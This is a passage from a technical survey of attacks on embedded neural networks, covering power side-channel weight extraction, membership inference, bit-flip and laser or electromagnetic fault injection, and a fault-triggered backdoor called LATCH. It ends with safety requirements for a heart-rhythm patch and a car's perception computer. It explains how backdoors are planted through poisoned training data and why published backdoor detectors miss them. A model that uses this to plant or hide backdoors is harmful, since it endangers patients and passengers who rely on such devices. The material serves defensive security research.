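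Horvath and colleagues also measured electromagnetic emissions from a desktop graphics card while it ran a language model, recording them through glass from a metre away. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights and was looking for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first in one of three cases and near the top in the other two. They describe the attack as a proof of concept with limited practical use.

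*Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, October 2026) returned to microcontrollers, trying to recover all 32 bits of a floating-point weight from an Arm Cortex-M4. In a preparatory stage called profiling, the attacker loads known weights onto a device of the same type and learns how its power use varies with the number of 1 bits. The team recorded 50,000 traces from 500 random networks for this stage. They then recovered a fixed weight of 1.43 exactly in 99 of 100 trials with 171 traces, and in every trial with 263 or more.

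The doubling problem appeared here too. The first search produced six candidates: the true weight, its half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth, and its negative. Halving a floating-point number usually changes only its exponent, the part that stores the power of two, so these candidates predicted similar counts. They were much harder to rule out than the floating-point values closest to the true weight. In one run, the 1,024 closest values ranked below the true weight after 7 traces, but eliminating the last candidate that differed by a power of two took 446 traces.

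The researchers targeted one of the 67 weights. It was the easiest to attack because they controlled its input and no earlier products affected the result. They also profiled and attacked the same physical board, whereas an attacker would normally profile one patch and attack another. Small differences between the two chips could make the profile less accurate.

### Why a network is harder to extract than a key

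Attacks on small networks and first layers provide little evidence about whether an attacker could recover a complete, useful model. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues tested this in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026), using a simulation that strongly favoured the attacker. The attacker knew the network's structure and received a noise-free count of the 1 bits, or of the changed bits, at every step of every sum. If correlation analysis fails under these conditions, better measuring equipment can't make it work.

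| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher | 1 (first round only) | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

For the networks, success meant a copy as accurate as the original, even if some of its weights were wrong. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are image networks with almost the same number of weights, so depth seems to matter far more than size. Within VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for an approximate copy of the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. The number of traces needed grew exponentially with depth, which contradicts the linear growth estimated by Batina and colleagues. The largest ResNet-18 attempt used more than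 $5,000 worth of computing time.

Qaiss and colleagues identify two causes, one of which is rounding. Their networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which become more widely spaced as they get larger. The next such number after 8 is 8.0078125. Suppose a running sum has reached 8 and the next input is 0.01. A weight of 0.2 would add 0.002 and a weight of 0.3 would add 0.003. Both amounts are less than half the gap to the next number, so the sum stays at 8 and the two weights produce identical traces.

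The researchers compared each correct weight with its nearest neighbour to see how often the two gave the same result. For about a quarter of the inputs, the two products were the same after rounding. Once the chip had added the second product in a sum, about half of the results were the same, and towards the end of long sums nearly all were. Even with 150,000 noise-free traces, the researchers did not recover every weight of the eight-layer network exactly.

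The other cause is that the data become less varied as they pass through a network. A cipher scrambles its input so that every intermediate value looks random, which gives an attacker many different values to compare. A network discards detail as it works towards an answer, so its deeper layers handle fewer distinct values, many of them 0. If a weight's input is always 0, every guess at the weight gives the same product, and the attacker can't find the weight.

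The attacker can partly compensate by choosing better inputs, such as real photographs, which produced more varied values in the deep layers than random noise did. For VGG-11, the researchers also checked every position in the picture where the chip applied a given weight, and used the position with the most varied inputs. When they used a fixed position instead, the attack failed even with 40,000 traces.

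These results also cast doubt on earlier demonstrations that used networks with random weights, which are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve with a real network. In random networks, values grew too large for the number format or shrank towards zero, and the simulated attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards. A trained network kept values in a useful range through more layers.

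However, an attacker rarely needs to recover every bit. The copy of the eight-layer network made from 5,000 traces was as accurate as the original, and adversarial examples designed on it fooled the original as often as those designed on an exact copy. Small errors in the weights tended to disappear through rounding or when ReLU set a negative value to 0. The copy was also better for designing adversarial examples than a substitute trained on similar photographs.

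A partial extraction can also help an attacker. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest, which took less data than training a new network. The more layers they had recovered, the better adversarial examples made with the resulting network worked on the original. An attacker could do the same with the vehicle's perception computer, recovering the first layers from measurements and training the others on examples.

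These results did not include noise. Adding a small amount increased the number of traces needed by a factor of about 100. To find a realistic level, the researchers adjusted the noise until their simulation reproduced published results from a graphics processor. At that level, 12.24 million traces recovered only 33.9% of the first-layer weights of a trained image network and 1.74% of those in the second layer. They conclude that extracting a complete model under realistic conditions will require new methods, because better equipment and more traces are unlikely to be enough.

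### What changes for a small 8-bit network

The patch's network differs from those in the simulation in number format, size and the chip it runs on. Qaiss and colleagues say that integer arithmetic may make extraction easier, but did not test this. Horvath and colleagues attacked 8-bit weights, but on a graphics processor and only in the first layer. None of these studies extracted a complete, trained 8-bit network from a microcontroller, so the following assessment is partly inference.

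The rounding problem should largely disappear in a network that computes with small integers. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) describes how such a network multiplies the integers, adds the products in a wider format and rescales only afterwards. A sum of 300 products of signed 8-bit numbers stays below 5 million, and a 32-bit integer can hold more than 2 billion, so the chip can add the products exactly. Changing a weight by 1 then changes the sum whenever its input is not 0.

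Negative weights should also be easier to recognise in integer format than in floating point. In floating point, 3 and −3 differ in a single bit. If all the inputs are positive, switching between them changes the predicted number of ones in every product by the same amount, which correlation ignores. Processors normally store a negative integer by inverting the bits of the positive one and adding 1, so the change varies with the input. With the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 7, the 32-bit products contain 2, 2, 2 and 3 ones for a weight of 3, and 31, 30, 31 and 30 for a weight of −3.

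The loss of variety in deeper layers comes from the network itself, so integer arithmetic doesn't remove it and may make it slightly worse, because an 8-bit value has only 256 levels. But data has less chance to become uniform in a network with few layers. The attacker can also supply realistic, varied inputs by playing public heart recordings, including abnormal ones, to the patch.

Noise is probably the greatest difference. In the simulation, the realistic setting corresponded to noise about 850 times as large as the effect of one bit. Fillo and colleagues measured noise two to three times as large as that effect on their microcontroller. When Qaiss and colleagues simulated noise four times as large as the effect, about 200,000 traces were enough to make a usable copy of the eight-layer network. At 9 milliseconds per inference, the patch would perform 200,000 inferences in half an hour.

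This estimate combines two different experiments and probably makes the attack look easier than it is. Fillo and colleagues used a research board with built-in measuring electronics, whereas a finished patch has a radio, a power supply and other components that add noise. The attacker must also feed heartbeats directly to the model, or the inferences would take more than two days. The attacker must also keep control of the inputs as they pass through the filtering and beat detection.

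Keeping the network's structure secret would provide little protection. According to *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025), the number of neurons per layer remained visible in a Cortex-M4's power traces even when the chip shuffled the order of its multiplications as a defence. The inference library and file format are often public, which helps an attacker predict the order of operations.

A well-equipped laboratory could plausibly extract the model from the patch, but this has not been demonstrated. Doing so takes more effort than training an imitation, so it makes most sense for someone who needs a nearly exact copy to design adversarial examples. Extraction from the vehicle computer looks implausible. Its networks are deep and its processor is noisy, so none of the published methods comes close to recovering a whole perception model.

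### Finding out who was in the training data

Power traces can also reveal information about the people whose data trained a model. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained on people with a certain disease. Anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person has the disease.

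These attacks usually rely on the model's outputs, because a model tends to be more confident and more often correct on examples it was trained on. In October 2026, Sanjaya and Mishra showed that an attacker does not need the outputs. They trained four networks, ran them on a microcontroller, and recorded traces for images that were in the networks' training sets and images that were not. They trained a classifier on these traces to separate the two groups, then applied it to traces from a target network trained on other images.

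The experiments used two microcontrollers, a 32-bit Cortex-M4 and an 8-bit XMEGA, running small image networks that mostly used 8-bit weights. The main measure was the probability that the attack gives a random training image a higher score than a random image from outside the training set, which would be 0.5 for guessing. It ranged from 0.58 to 0.91, depending on the images, the network and the chip. The most useful part of the trace came at the end of the inference, when the chip picks the class with the highest score.

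The highest result came from a network that had largely memorised its training data. It was right on 93.9% of its training images but only 19.0% of new ones, so a correct answer alone was a strong hint that an image had been in the training set. When Sanjaya and Mishra included only correctly classified images, the result fell from 0.91 to 0.69. For a digit classifier that was right on 92% of new images, the result was just 0.62.

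An attacker who wants to expose a particular patient needs to avoid false positives. When limited to wrongly flagging 1% of images from outside the training set, the attack identified about 20% of the memorising network's training images but only 1.4% of the digit classifier's. For a model that works well on new patients, a positive result would therefore be weak evidence about any one person.

The attacker also needs the person's record and its correct label, the network's structure, similar data for training their own networks, and an identical device for profiling. Sanjaya and Mishra tested only images. The heart-rhythm autoencoder has no class scores to compare. However, it may rebuild beats from its training set more accurately than other beats, and the power trace might reflect this, though nobody in these studies has tested that.

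An attacker who already knows the weights can also reverse the method to look for the input. Batina and colleagues recovered an unknown input value from a single trace, because the chip multiplied it by many known weights in turn. In the patch, the input is the wearer's heartbeat, which an attacker close enough to measure the chip could probably record more easily with a pair of electrodes.

Training a model on more data makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether a particular example was in the training set. When Sanjaya and Mishra increased the digit classifier's training set from 200 to 5,000 images, the membership attack's score on the Cortex-M4 fell from 0.79 to 0.57. The classifier's accuracy on new images also rose from 70% to 95%, which gives the manufacturer of a medical device a second reason to collect data from more patients.

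## Tampering with a model

Tampering is an unauthorised change to a model, the code around it or the computation. Unlike copying a model or measuring its power use, which leave the device working as before, tampering can alter the outputs that a patient or passenger depends on.

### What counts as tampering

A sticker on a road sign can make a vehicle misread the sign. The altered sign is an adversarial example rather than a case of tampering, because only the scene in front of the camera has changed. The model, the code and the processor are as the manufacturer left them, so checking the device for changes would find nothing.

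Radiation can flip a bit in a chip's memory and change a weight. This is a fault rather than tampering, because nobody caused it. The difference matters when estimating risk, since radiation strikes bits at random while an attacker can choose the most harmful ones. But a check that detects a wrong weight works in both cases, and the device should stop relying on the model whatever the cause.

Reinstalling an outdated model is tampering even if the file is unaltered, because the manufacturer no longer authorises that version. For example, a manufacturer might replace a model because it misses a dangerous heart rhythm, and someone might then reinstall the old one. The old file's signature is still valid, so a signature check alone would accept it. The device also needs rollback prevention, which refuses outdated versions.

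Changing a preprocessing constant is also tampering, even if every weight is intact. In the earlier quantisation example, the patch divides the heart signal by a scale of 0.02 mV and adds a zero point of −28, so a peak of 1.6 mV becomes 52. If someone changes the scale in the preprocessing code to 0.04 mV, the same peak becomes 12. The network's input scale is still 0.02 mV, so 12 corresponds to 0.8 mV. Every heartbeat now reaches the network at half its height, and a check of the model file does not detect the change because it is in the preprocessing code.

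The hardest case is a patient who alters their own patch, for instance by raising the alarm threshold after too many false alarms. This is tampering in the sense used here, even though the patient owns the device and puts nobody else at risk, because authority to change a safety function lies with whoever is responsible for the device's safety. The manufacturer tested the patch with the old threshold. Using a sensitivity setting that the manufacturer provides is not tampering. The patient may have a good reason for altering the patch, and calling it tampering is not an accusation, but the clinic needs to know that the patch no longer works as tested.

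### Replacing the model, corrupting an update, planting a backdoor

The simplest way to tamper with a model is to overwrite it. In their survey of tinyML security, Huckelberry and colleagues explain that someone who can read and write a device's flash can replace the model, edit its weights or change the preprocessing code. Without read access, the attacker may only be able to overwrite the firmware as a whole. On a badly configured device, a USB or debugging connection is enough to do this.

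The survey rates the severity of attacks from 0 to 10. Writing to flash through a debugging connection scores 6.1 and fault injection 5.7. Corrupting a model update scores 7.5 because the attacker can do it over a nearby network without physical access to the device.

Backdoors score only 4.2, but that score is for an attacker with physical access to a device, which a supplier doesn't need. The manufacturer authorises the supplier's file but not the behaviour hidden in it, so a supplier's backdoor counts as tampering even though the file's signature is genuine.

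Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that contain a trigger and have the wrong label. The patch's autoencoder learns from normal heartbeats only, so a supplier could add abnormal beats with a small artificial notch. The network would probably learn to rebuild these beats well, so the error would stay below the alarm threshold whenever the notch appeared. Ordinary test recordings wouldn't reveal the problem because they don't contain the notch. This example is hypothetical, since the published experiments on backdoors in microcontrollers use images.

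An attacker can also make much smaller changes, to a few weights or to a single step of the computation.

### What one flipped bit does

Chips normally store an 8-bit weight in two's complement, a format in which the top bit has a negative value. In Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, the formula for a weight, written out for 8 bits, is

weight = scale × (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀)

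where each b is 0 or 1. The integer 5 is 00000101. Flipping a single bit has very different effects depending on its position:

| Stored bits | Integer | Weight at a scale of 0.02 | Contribution to the neuron for an input of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000101 (original) | 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 10000101 (top bit flipped) | −123 | −2.46 | −3.69 |
| 00000100 (lowest bit flipped) | 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The first change reverses the weight's sign and makes its magnitude almost 25 times as large. The network would probably give the same answer after the second change, since quantisation already causes errors of similar size.

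Even so, an 8-bit weight must stay between −128 and 127, so a single flip moves it by at most 2.56 at this scale. Floating-point numbers have no such limit in practice. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight of 0.1 changes it to about 3.4 × 10³⁷, which is far larger than everything else in the sum. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) reports that one such flip in a randomly chosen weight can ruin a full-precision image network.

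### Finding the bits that matter

The heartbeat network has about 1.4 million weight bits, and flipping most of them would make little difference. An attacker who can flip only a few has to choose well. Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, write the task as

maximise Σ L(M(xᵢ; W′), yᵢ), while HD(W′, W) ≤ S

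Here M(xᵢ; W′) is the network's output for input xᵢ with the altered weights W′, yᵢ is the correct label, and L measures the error. HD is the number of bits that differ between the altered and the original weights, and S is the maximum number of bits the attacker can flip.

There are far too many combinations to try them all. The best-known shortcut, the Bit-Flip Attack, uses gradients, as the design of adversarial examples does:

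1. Run a small set of labelled inputs and calculate how strongly each bit affects the error.
2. Flip the most promising bits one at a time, measure the damage, and restore each one.
3. Keep the most harmful flip, then start again with the altered network.

The 2021 overview describes a simulation in which flipping 13 of 93 million bits, chosen by this search, reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1%, equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 classes.

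A model that always fails is easy to notice, so Bai and colleagues looked for less obvious changes. They treated every bit as an unknown that can be 0 or 1 and minimised

λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₁ is small when the network makes the mistake the attacker wants, and L₂ is small when it still classifies other inputs correctly. The two λ values set the balance between these goals. The attack also limits the number of bit flips. In an 8-bit ResNet-18, an average of about seven flips made the network put one chosen image in the wrong class, while its accuracy on other images dropped by only 0.09%. An average of 3.4 flips, combined with a trigger pattern added to the images, created a backdoor that worked on 95.6% of images.

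Bai and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows every weight and its place in memory, and can flip any bit. An exact copy of the model would provide the weights and let the attacker search offline for bits to flip, but the attacker would still need a way to flip them on a real device. One method is Rowhammer, in which software accesses rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Researchers have used it to carry out the Bit-Flip Attack on a desktop processor. Rowhammer affects DRAM, the main memory of larger computers, so it doesn't work on a microcontroller that keeps its weights in flash. The vehicle's perception computer does need a lot of DRAM, so a remote attacker who can run software on it might not need physical access.

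### Laser faults in microcontrollers

On microcontrollers, researchers first used lasers, which can disturb a single bit. *Laser-induced Single-bit Faults in Flash Memory* (Colombier, Menu and colleagues, 2018) reported such faults in a 32-bit chip. As the processor reads the flash, the laser creates an extra current in a memory cell, and the chip reads the bit as 1. The stored bit doesn't change, so a check of the flash before or after the attack would find the model intact.

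This laser method can turn a 0 into a 1 but not the reverse. It can change the 8-bit integer 5 (00000101) into −123 (10000101) by setting the top bit to 1. The integer −5 is 11111011, so the laser can only change its single 0, which gives −1. The attacker therefore has to search for 0 bits that would cause harm if changed to 1.

The 2023 study tried this on a Cortex-M3 microcontroller with a tiny network that sorts iris flowers into three species. The researchers fired the laser each time the chip loaded a weight of the hidden layer, 40 times per inference. Setting five bits reduced the network's accuracy from 96% to about 30%, no better than guessing. Because the flash memory delivered four weights at a time, a laser fixed on one position could affect only a quarter of the weights.

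Lasers can also make a processor skip an instruction. Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) did this in *DeepLaser* while an 8-bit microcontroller was computing activation functions. Skipping one instruction made a ReLU neuron output 0 whatever its input, and skipping another changed a sigmoid neuron's output from y to 1 − y. The team also simulated these faults in a digit classifier. To succeed more than half the time, an attacker had to hit at least half the sigmoid neurons in a layer, or three quarters of the ReLU neurons. That would require many precisely timed laser shots during a single inference.

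Skipping an instruction does more damage in the code that controls the whole calculation. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) ran a network that recognises types of clothing on a Cortex-M4. Its first layer applies 32 filters to the image in a loop. The researchers skipped the instruction that sends the processor back to the start of the loop, which left the remaining filters unused. One fault at the first filter reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing. In simulations, though, accuracy was still 75 to 82% when almost half the filters were skipped, so the damage depends heavily on when the fault occurs.

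Gaine and colleagues caused this fault with a laser and with an electromagnetic pulse. To use the laser, they had to open the chip and run it at half speed. The pulse worked only over about one eight-hundredth of the chip's surface and sometimes crashed the board, but its effect on accuracy closely matched the simulation.

### Electromagnetic pulses

A pulse from a small coil can disturb a chip through its packaging. It usually affects a larger area than a laser, so the attacker has less control over which bits change. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) tested how much one pulse damages weights stored in different number formats. They loaded sections of four image networks onto a 4 MB memory chip, applied the pulse, read the damaged weights back and ran the networks on a separate graphics processor.

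The pulse changed about 6 to 8% of the bits in every format. The floating-point networks failed almost completely because some weights became enormous and about 1.3% of the 32-bit weights were no longer valid numbers. An 8-bit version of VGG-11 still classified around 70% of images correctly, roughly as many as before. About 2.5 million wrong bits in a 4 MB section therefore did less harm to this network than 13 carefully chosen bits did to ResNet-18.

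Breier and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited range of 8-bit weights. The pattern of damage may also have helped. Many of the damaged bytes were 11111111 or 11111110, which are −1 and −2 in two's complement. The pulse would therefore have moved many weights close to zero, where they do little harm. Pulses on another chip might produce larger values, so the result doesn't show that 8-bit models are generally safe.

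A complete device can be much more vulnerable. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) attacked a commercial neural accelerator built as a USB stick. They loaded three networks that classify photographs and applied one pulse per trial, running 256 trials for each combination of network and pulse timing.

In 18 to 31% of trials, accuracy fell from more than 70% to below 5% and stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model, which restored normal accuracy every time. During these collapses, the stick reported no error and kept returning answers, in some cases giving every image the same label. In another 12 to 40% of trials, the stick stopped responding, which a host computer can easily detect.

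The pulse also worked on an idle stick that had already loaded its model. An attacker therefore doesn't have to time the pulse to a particular calculation or know anything about the weights. A device that checks its model only while loading it would keep using the damaged copy. This is a particular concern for the vehicle computer because it also loads its models from storage into working memory. The patch reads its weights directly from flash, so the finding may not apply to it in the same way.

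The researchers removed the stick's casing and ran about 16,000 trials to search for effective settings, so the success rates apply to spots they already knew to be vulnerable. They say electromagnetic faults resemble those caused by radiation but can't be used to predict how often radiation will cause faults.

### LATCH: a fault as the trigger for a backdoor

Most of these faults simply make the network fail. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, combined a fault with a backdoor so that the attacker can choose the wrong answer. They call the attack LATCH and published it in July 2026. It has three stages:

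1. On a board like the victim's, the attacker looks for a fault that reliably changes one intermediate value to a known number, such as 127.
2. Before delivery, the attacker trains or edits the model so that this value in this position leads to a chosen answer.
3. When the finished device runs the model, the attacker causes the fault.

For the second stage, the researchers usually poisoned the training data. In 10% of the examples, they set the intermediate value to the trigger and changed the label to class 7. They also created a version without training data by editing weights in three layers so that a high value at the trigger position was carried directly to class 7. Without the fault, the poisoned digit classifiers were still about 99% accurate, and the edited one was 97.4% accurate.

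The researchers tested LATCH on Cortex-M4 microcontrollers with 8-bit networks. The table gives the share of attempts in which an electromagnetic pulse or a brief drop in supply voltage produced the intended fault.

| Where the fault occurs | Images | Pulse | Voltage drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel of the input | Digits | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| First convolutional layer | Digits | 20.2% | 99.9% |
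| Second convolutional layer | Digits | 17.8% | 100% |
| One multiplication instruction in the second layer | Digits | 13.0% | Not tested |
| Second convolutional layer | Small colour photos | 5.8% | 100% |

The network chose class 7 whenever the intended fault occurred, so the often-quoted success rate of 100% applies only after a successful fault. For the multiplication instruction, the attackers needed a median of six attempts. The same faults had no effect on models without the backdoor, because a change to one intermediate value is normally too small to matter.

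Repeated attempts may not work against the patch. If it raises an alarm after ten abnormal beats in a row, an attacker trying to hide a lasting arrhythmia has to make at least one beat in every ten look normal. With a success rate of 13% per beat, about a quarter of ten-beat stretches would contain no successful fault, so the alarm would soon go off. Causing a false alarm would take ten successes in a row, which is practically impossible at that rate. Both attacks would be feasible with the success rates for voltage drops, provided someone could plant a similar backdoor in a heart-rhythm model.

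Hommes and colleagues also tried four published methods for detecting backdoors. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small change to the input that forces every image into one class. STRIP overlays other images on the input and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant. Activation Clustering looks for separate groups in the network's internal values, and ABS stimulates individual neurons to test whether any of them controls the answer.

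All four methods detected the backdoor with a pixel trigger in the digit classifier. Three detected the backdoor in the first convolutional layer, and only Activation Clustering detected the one in the second. For colour photos, three methods detected the pixel-trigger backdoor, one detected the backdoor in the first layer, and none detected the one in the second. Methods that search for a trigger in the input have little to find when the backdoor is in a layer, because the attacker never changes the image.

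The researchers then adapted STRIP by injecting the fault during the test. The adapted version found the backdoor almost every time, but it also rejected nearly all harmless inputs. The researchers think a better-balanced version is possible but have not built one. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on these tests to rule out such a backdoor in a supplier's model. Detecting the fault while the model runs is a separate defence.

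LATCH is also hard to carry out, because the attacker has to alter the model before delivery and later be near the device with the right equipment. The researchers had added signals to the program to mark when the target calculation began, which a finished product wouldn't have. They suggest using the chip's power trace for timing instead, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### How practical these attacks are

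Most of the experiments gave the attacker advantages that would be hard to obtain outside a laboratory.

| Experiment | Target | Access to the chip | Advantages over a real attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumont and colleagues, 2023 | Microcontroller | Packaging milled away | Full knowledge of the model, timing signal in the program |
| Gaine and colleagues, 2023 | Microcontroller | Chip opened for the laser | Timing signal from the device |
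| Breier and colleagues, 2026 | Separate memory chip | Coil just above the chip | Only the weights at risk, with no running device to crash |
| Kučerák and colleagues, 2026 | Commercial accelerator | Casing removed | Long search for vulnerable spots, free choice of model |
| Hommes and colleagues, 2026 | Microcontrollers | Coil near the chip, or a connection to its power supply | Backdoor already in place, timing signals in the program |

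None of these studies tampered with a working medical device or vehicle. Their models classified flowers, digits, clothing or photographs. Such standard data sets make experiments easy to compare, but mislabeling a digit is very different from missing an arrhythmia or causing a collision. The Neural Compute Stick is a real product, but the researchers attacked networks they had loaded onto it themselves.

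Equipment is becoming less of an obstacle. In 2024, Huckelberry and colleagues wrote that fault attacks often require "nation-state level tooling", extremely detailed knowledge of the device and methods that may break it. This is still true of laser attacks, but in their two 2026 experiments, Breier, Kučerák and Hou used a commercial pulse generator and positioned it with parts from ordinary 3D printers. Skill, time and spare devices to practise on probably limit attackers more than the price of equipment.

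Getting close enough is harder, because an attacker would have to hold a coil over a patch on someone's chest, or connect wires to it, while the patch is working. As with altered inputs, anyone that close could just take the patch off. In a moving car, the equipment would have to be inside the vehicle, next to the perception computer, and someone with that access could cut a cable or damage the brakes. As Breier and colleagues point out, an attacker who only wants to stop a device can cut off its power.

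A fault attack makes more sense when the device must appear to work normally, or when the attacker can work on it in private. A driver whose licence depends on a normal heart recording could experiment on the patch at home for days, although it would still be easier to have a healthy friend wear it.

Attacks that reach many devices at once are more worrying for patients and passengers. A corrupted update or a supplier's backdoor can affect a whole product line without anyone going near a patient or a car. A supplier would also find it much easier to trigger a backdoor with an ordinary input, such as a pattern on a road sign, than with a fault, though existing tests are more likely to detect an input trigger.

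Fault injection can still help with these larger attacks. Huckelberry and colleagues note that attackers have used it to bypass secure boot, which checks the software's signature at start-up. One successful fault there could let an attacker run their own model without having to disturb every later inference.

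## What safety-critical use requires

Safety means freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever the cause, while security means resistance to deliberate action. If a competitor copies the patch's model, security has failed but no patient is worse off. A design mistake that keeps an alarm from reaching the clinic could kill a patient without any attacker being involved.

The Zio AT, a heart-rhythm patch from the US company iRhythm, has failed in this way. An inspection record from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, describes a patient who lost consciousness during 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. The clinic learned of it a week later. iRhythm's investigation found that the patch had reached its limit on notifications. According to MassDevice, the patch stopped transmitting after 100 events reported by the patient or 500 detected automatically. The company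 called the limit a "design limitation". Cardiovascular Business reported a link between the limit and several missed arrhythmias, including two in patients who died.

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends assessing safety and security risks separately because the possible harms differ. Safety risks include injury, damage to property and delayed care when a device is unavailable. Security risks can also include harm to the manufacturer's business. Manufacturers have to use the findings of each assessment in the other, since a measure against one risk can create another. For example, a check that stops the patch from running an altered model can also stop it from raising an alarm.

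### Why failure rates do not cover an attacker

For random faults, safety engineers can estimate

rate of dangerous faults = rate of faults × share of faults that are dangerous

Suppose radiation flips one bit in a chip every million hours, and one flip in a thousand is dangerous. The chip then averages one dangerous fault every billion hours. Neither rate applies to an attacker who can choose which bit to flip and when. In the simulated attack on ResNet-18, flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million ruined the network. Thirteen random flips would have less than a 1 in 10⁹³ chance of hitting exactly those bits, although other combinations would also do damage.

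Redundancy has the same problem, because a corrupted update can replace both copies of a model at once. If each copy fails with a probability of one in a million in a given hour, the probability that both fail in the same hour is one in a trillion, but only if the failures are independent.

A check that works well against random faults may be useless against an attacker. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is a short checksum that a device stores with a file and recalculates later. A 32-bit CRC misses a random corruption only about once in four billion cases, but anyone who alters the file can also calculate and store a new CRC. The FDA therefore advises manufacturers not to rely on CRCs for security.

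FDA also considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents or modeling. It recommends assessing how easily someone could exploit a weakness, and expects exploitation to become easier during a product's life. Manufacturers still need failure rates for faults that occur without an attacker, such as those caused by chip aging and radiation.

### From a hazard to a requirement

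One way to work out what a device needs is to start with a possible injury and trace its causes. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) does this for d-Nav, software that predicts insulin doses. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. The model may recommend too much if it receives false glucose readings, which an attacker could send through a flaw in the patient's Wi-Fi router. The researchers had a language model write out the attack in nine steps but did not carry it out, and their method ignores any safety margins that might prevent the overdose.

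The d-Nav attack leaves the model and its code intact, so checking them would not help. Mitra and colleagues compared 15 medical devices that use machine learning with lists of known flaws in connected equipment, and judged that 11 were vulnerable to false data. They did not attack the devices themselves, so this is evidence only of possible routes of attack.

For the patch, the same reasoning has five steps:

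1. **Hazard:** a dangerous rhythm goes untreated.
2. **Model error:** the patch labels abnormal beats normal.
3. **Attack:** someone raises the alarm threshold or changes the preprocessing scale.
4. **Requirement:** the patch runs only an approved combination of model, preprocessing code and threshold.
5. **Evidence:** testers alter each of these in turn, and the patch detects every change.

The hazard for the car is hitting a pedestrian, and the model error is missing the pedestrian or reporting them too late. An attacker could cause a miss by changing the weights in working memory after the start-up check. The computer therefore has to check the weights again while the car is driving. To show that it does, testers can corrupt the loaded weights and measure how long the car takes to react.

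An attacker could also delay the model's answer by overloading the processor. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres a second, can detect a pedestrian 100 metres ahead and brakes at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² ÷ 2a = 30² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 56 metres

That leaves 44 metres, or about 1.5 seconds, to detect the pedestrian, decide to brake and apply the brakes. A security check that pauses the model for half a second would use a third of this time. Some protections also block other tasks while the model runs, and that delay counts against the same 1.5 seconds.

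The patch can take longer, but how much longer depends on the patient. According to the FDA, as quoted by MedTech Dive, high-risk patients need near real-time monitoring because a life-threatening arrhythmia requires timely treatment.

The table gives the main requirements for both devices. The time limits are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to derive its own.

| Property | Attack and resulting error | Patch | Vehicle computer | Evidence |
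|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Changed weights, code or threshold cause a missed rhythm or pedestrian | Check model, preprocessing and threshold at start-up and at intervals | Also check the copy in working memory while driving | Testers alter each item, and the device detects it in time |
| Authenticity | A model for another product, or false sensor data, causes wrong answers | Accept only a signed model for this patch | Also verify that data comes from the car's own sensors | The device rejects wrong files and false data |
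| Availability | Jamming, a drained battery or a used-up message limit silences alarms | Clinic learns of silence within an hour | A fallback works without the model | Testers disable each part in turn |
| Timing | Extra work delays the answer | Alarm within a minute | Reject outputs older than 0.2 seconds | Slowest response, measured under attack with all checks on |
| Confidentiality | A copy helps an attacker design altered inputs, or a leaked key lets them sign a model | No secret key shared between patches, and no open debug port | The same | Opening one device reveals no key that works on another |
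| Updates | An old or corrupted model brings back errors | Refuse unauthorised versions and survive interruption | The same, and install only when parked | Testers interrupt updates and offer old versions |
| Service life | Someone finds a flaw after sale | Fixes or replacements until the last patch expires | Fixes for as long as the car is in use | A timed exercise in delivering a fix |

Even an authorised update can cause harm. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA warned that iRhythm's algorithm changes could lead to missed arrhythmias, so a valid signature doesn't replace medical testing. The two devices differ most in service life. A clinic can replace a faulty patch, while a car may stay on the road long after its manufacturer has moved on to other vehicles. The FDA recommends keeping the original development and test tools so that engineers can still produce a safe fix years later.

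### Integrity and availability before secrecy

A wrong or missing answer from the model can injure a patient or passenger, whereas stealing the model doesn't by itself change its answers. A microcontroller has little memory, time and energy for protection, so measures that keep the answers correct and on time should come first. Secrecy is harder to restore than correctness, because a manufacturer can replace a tampered model but can't take back published weights.

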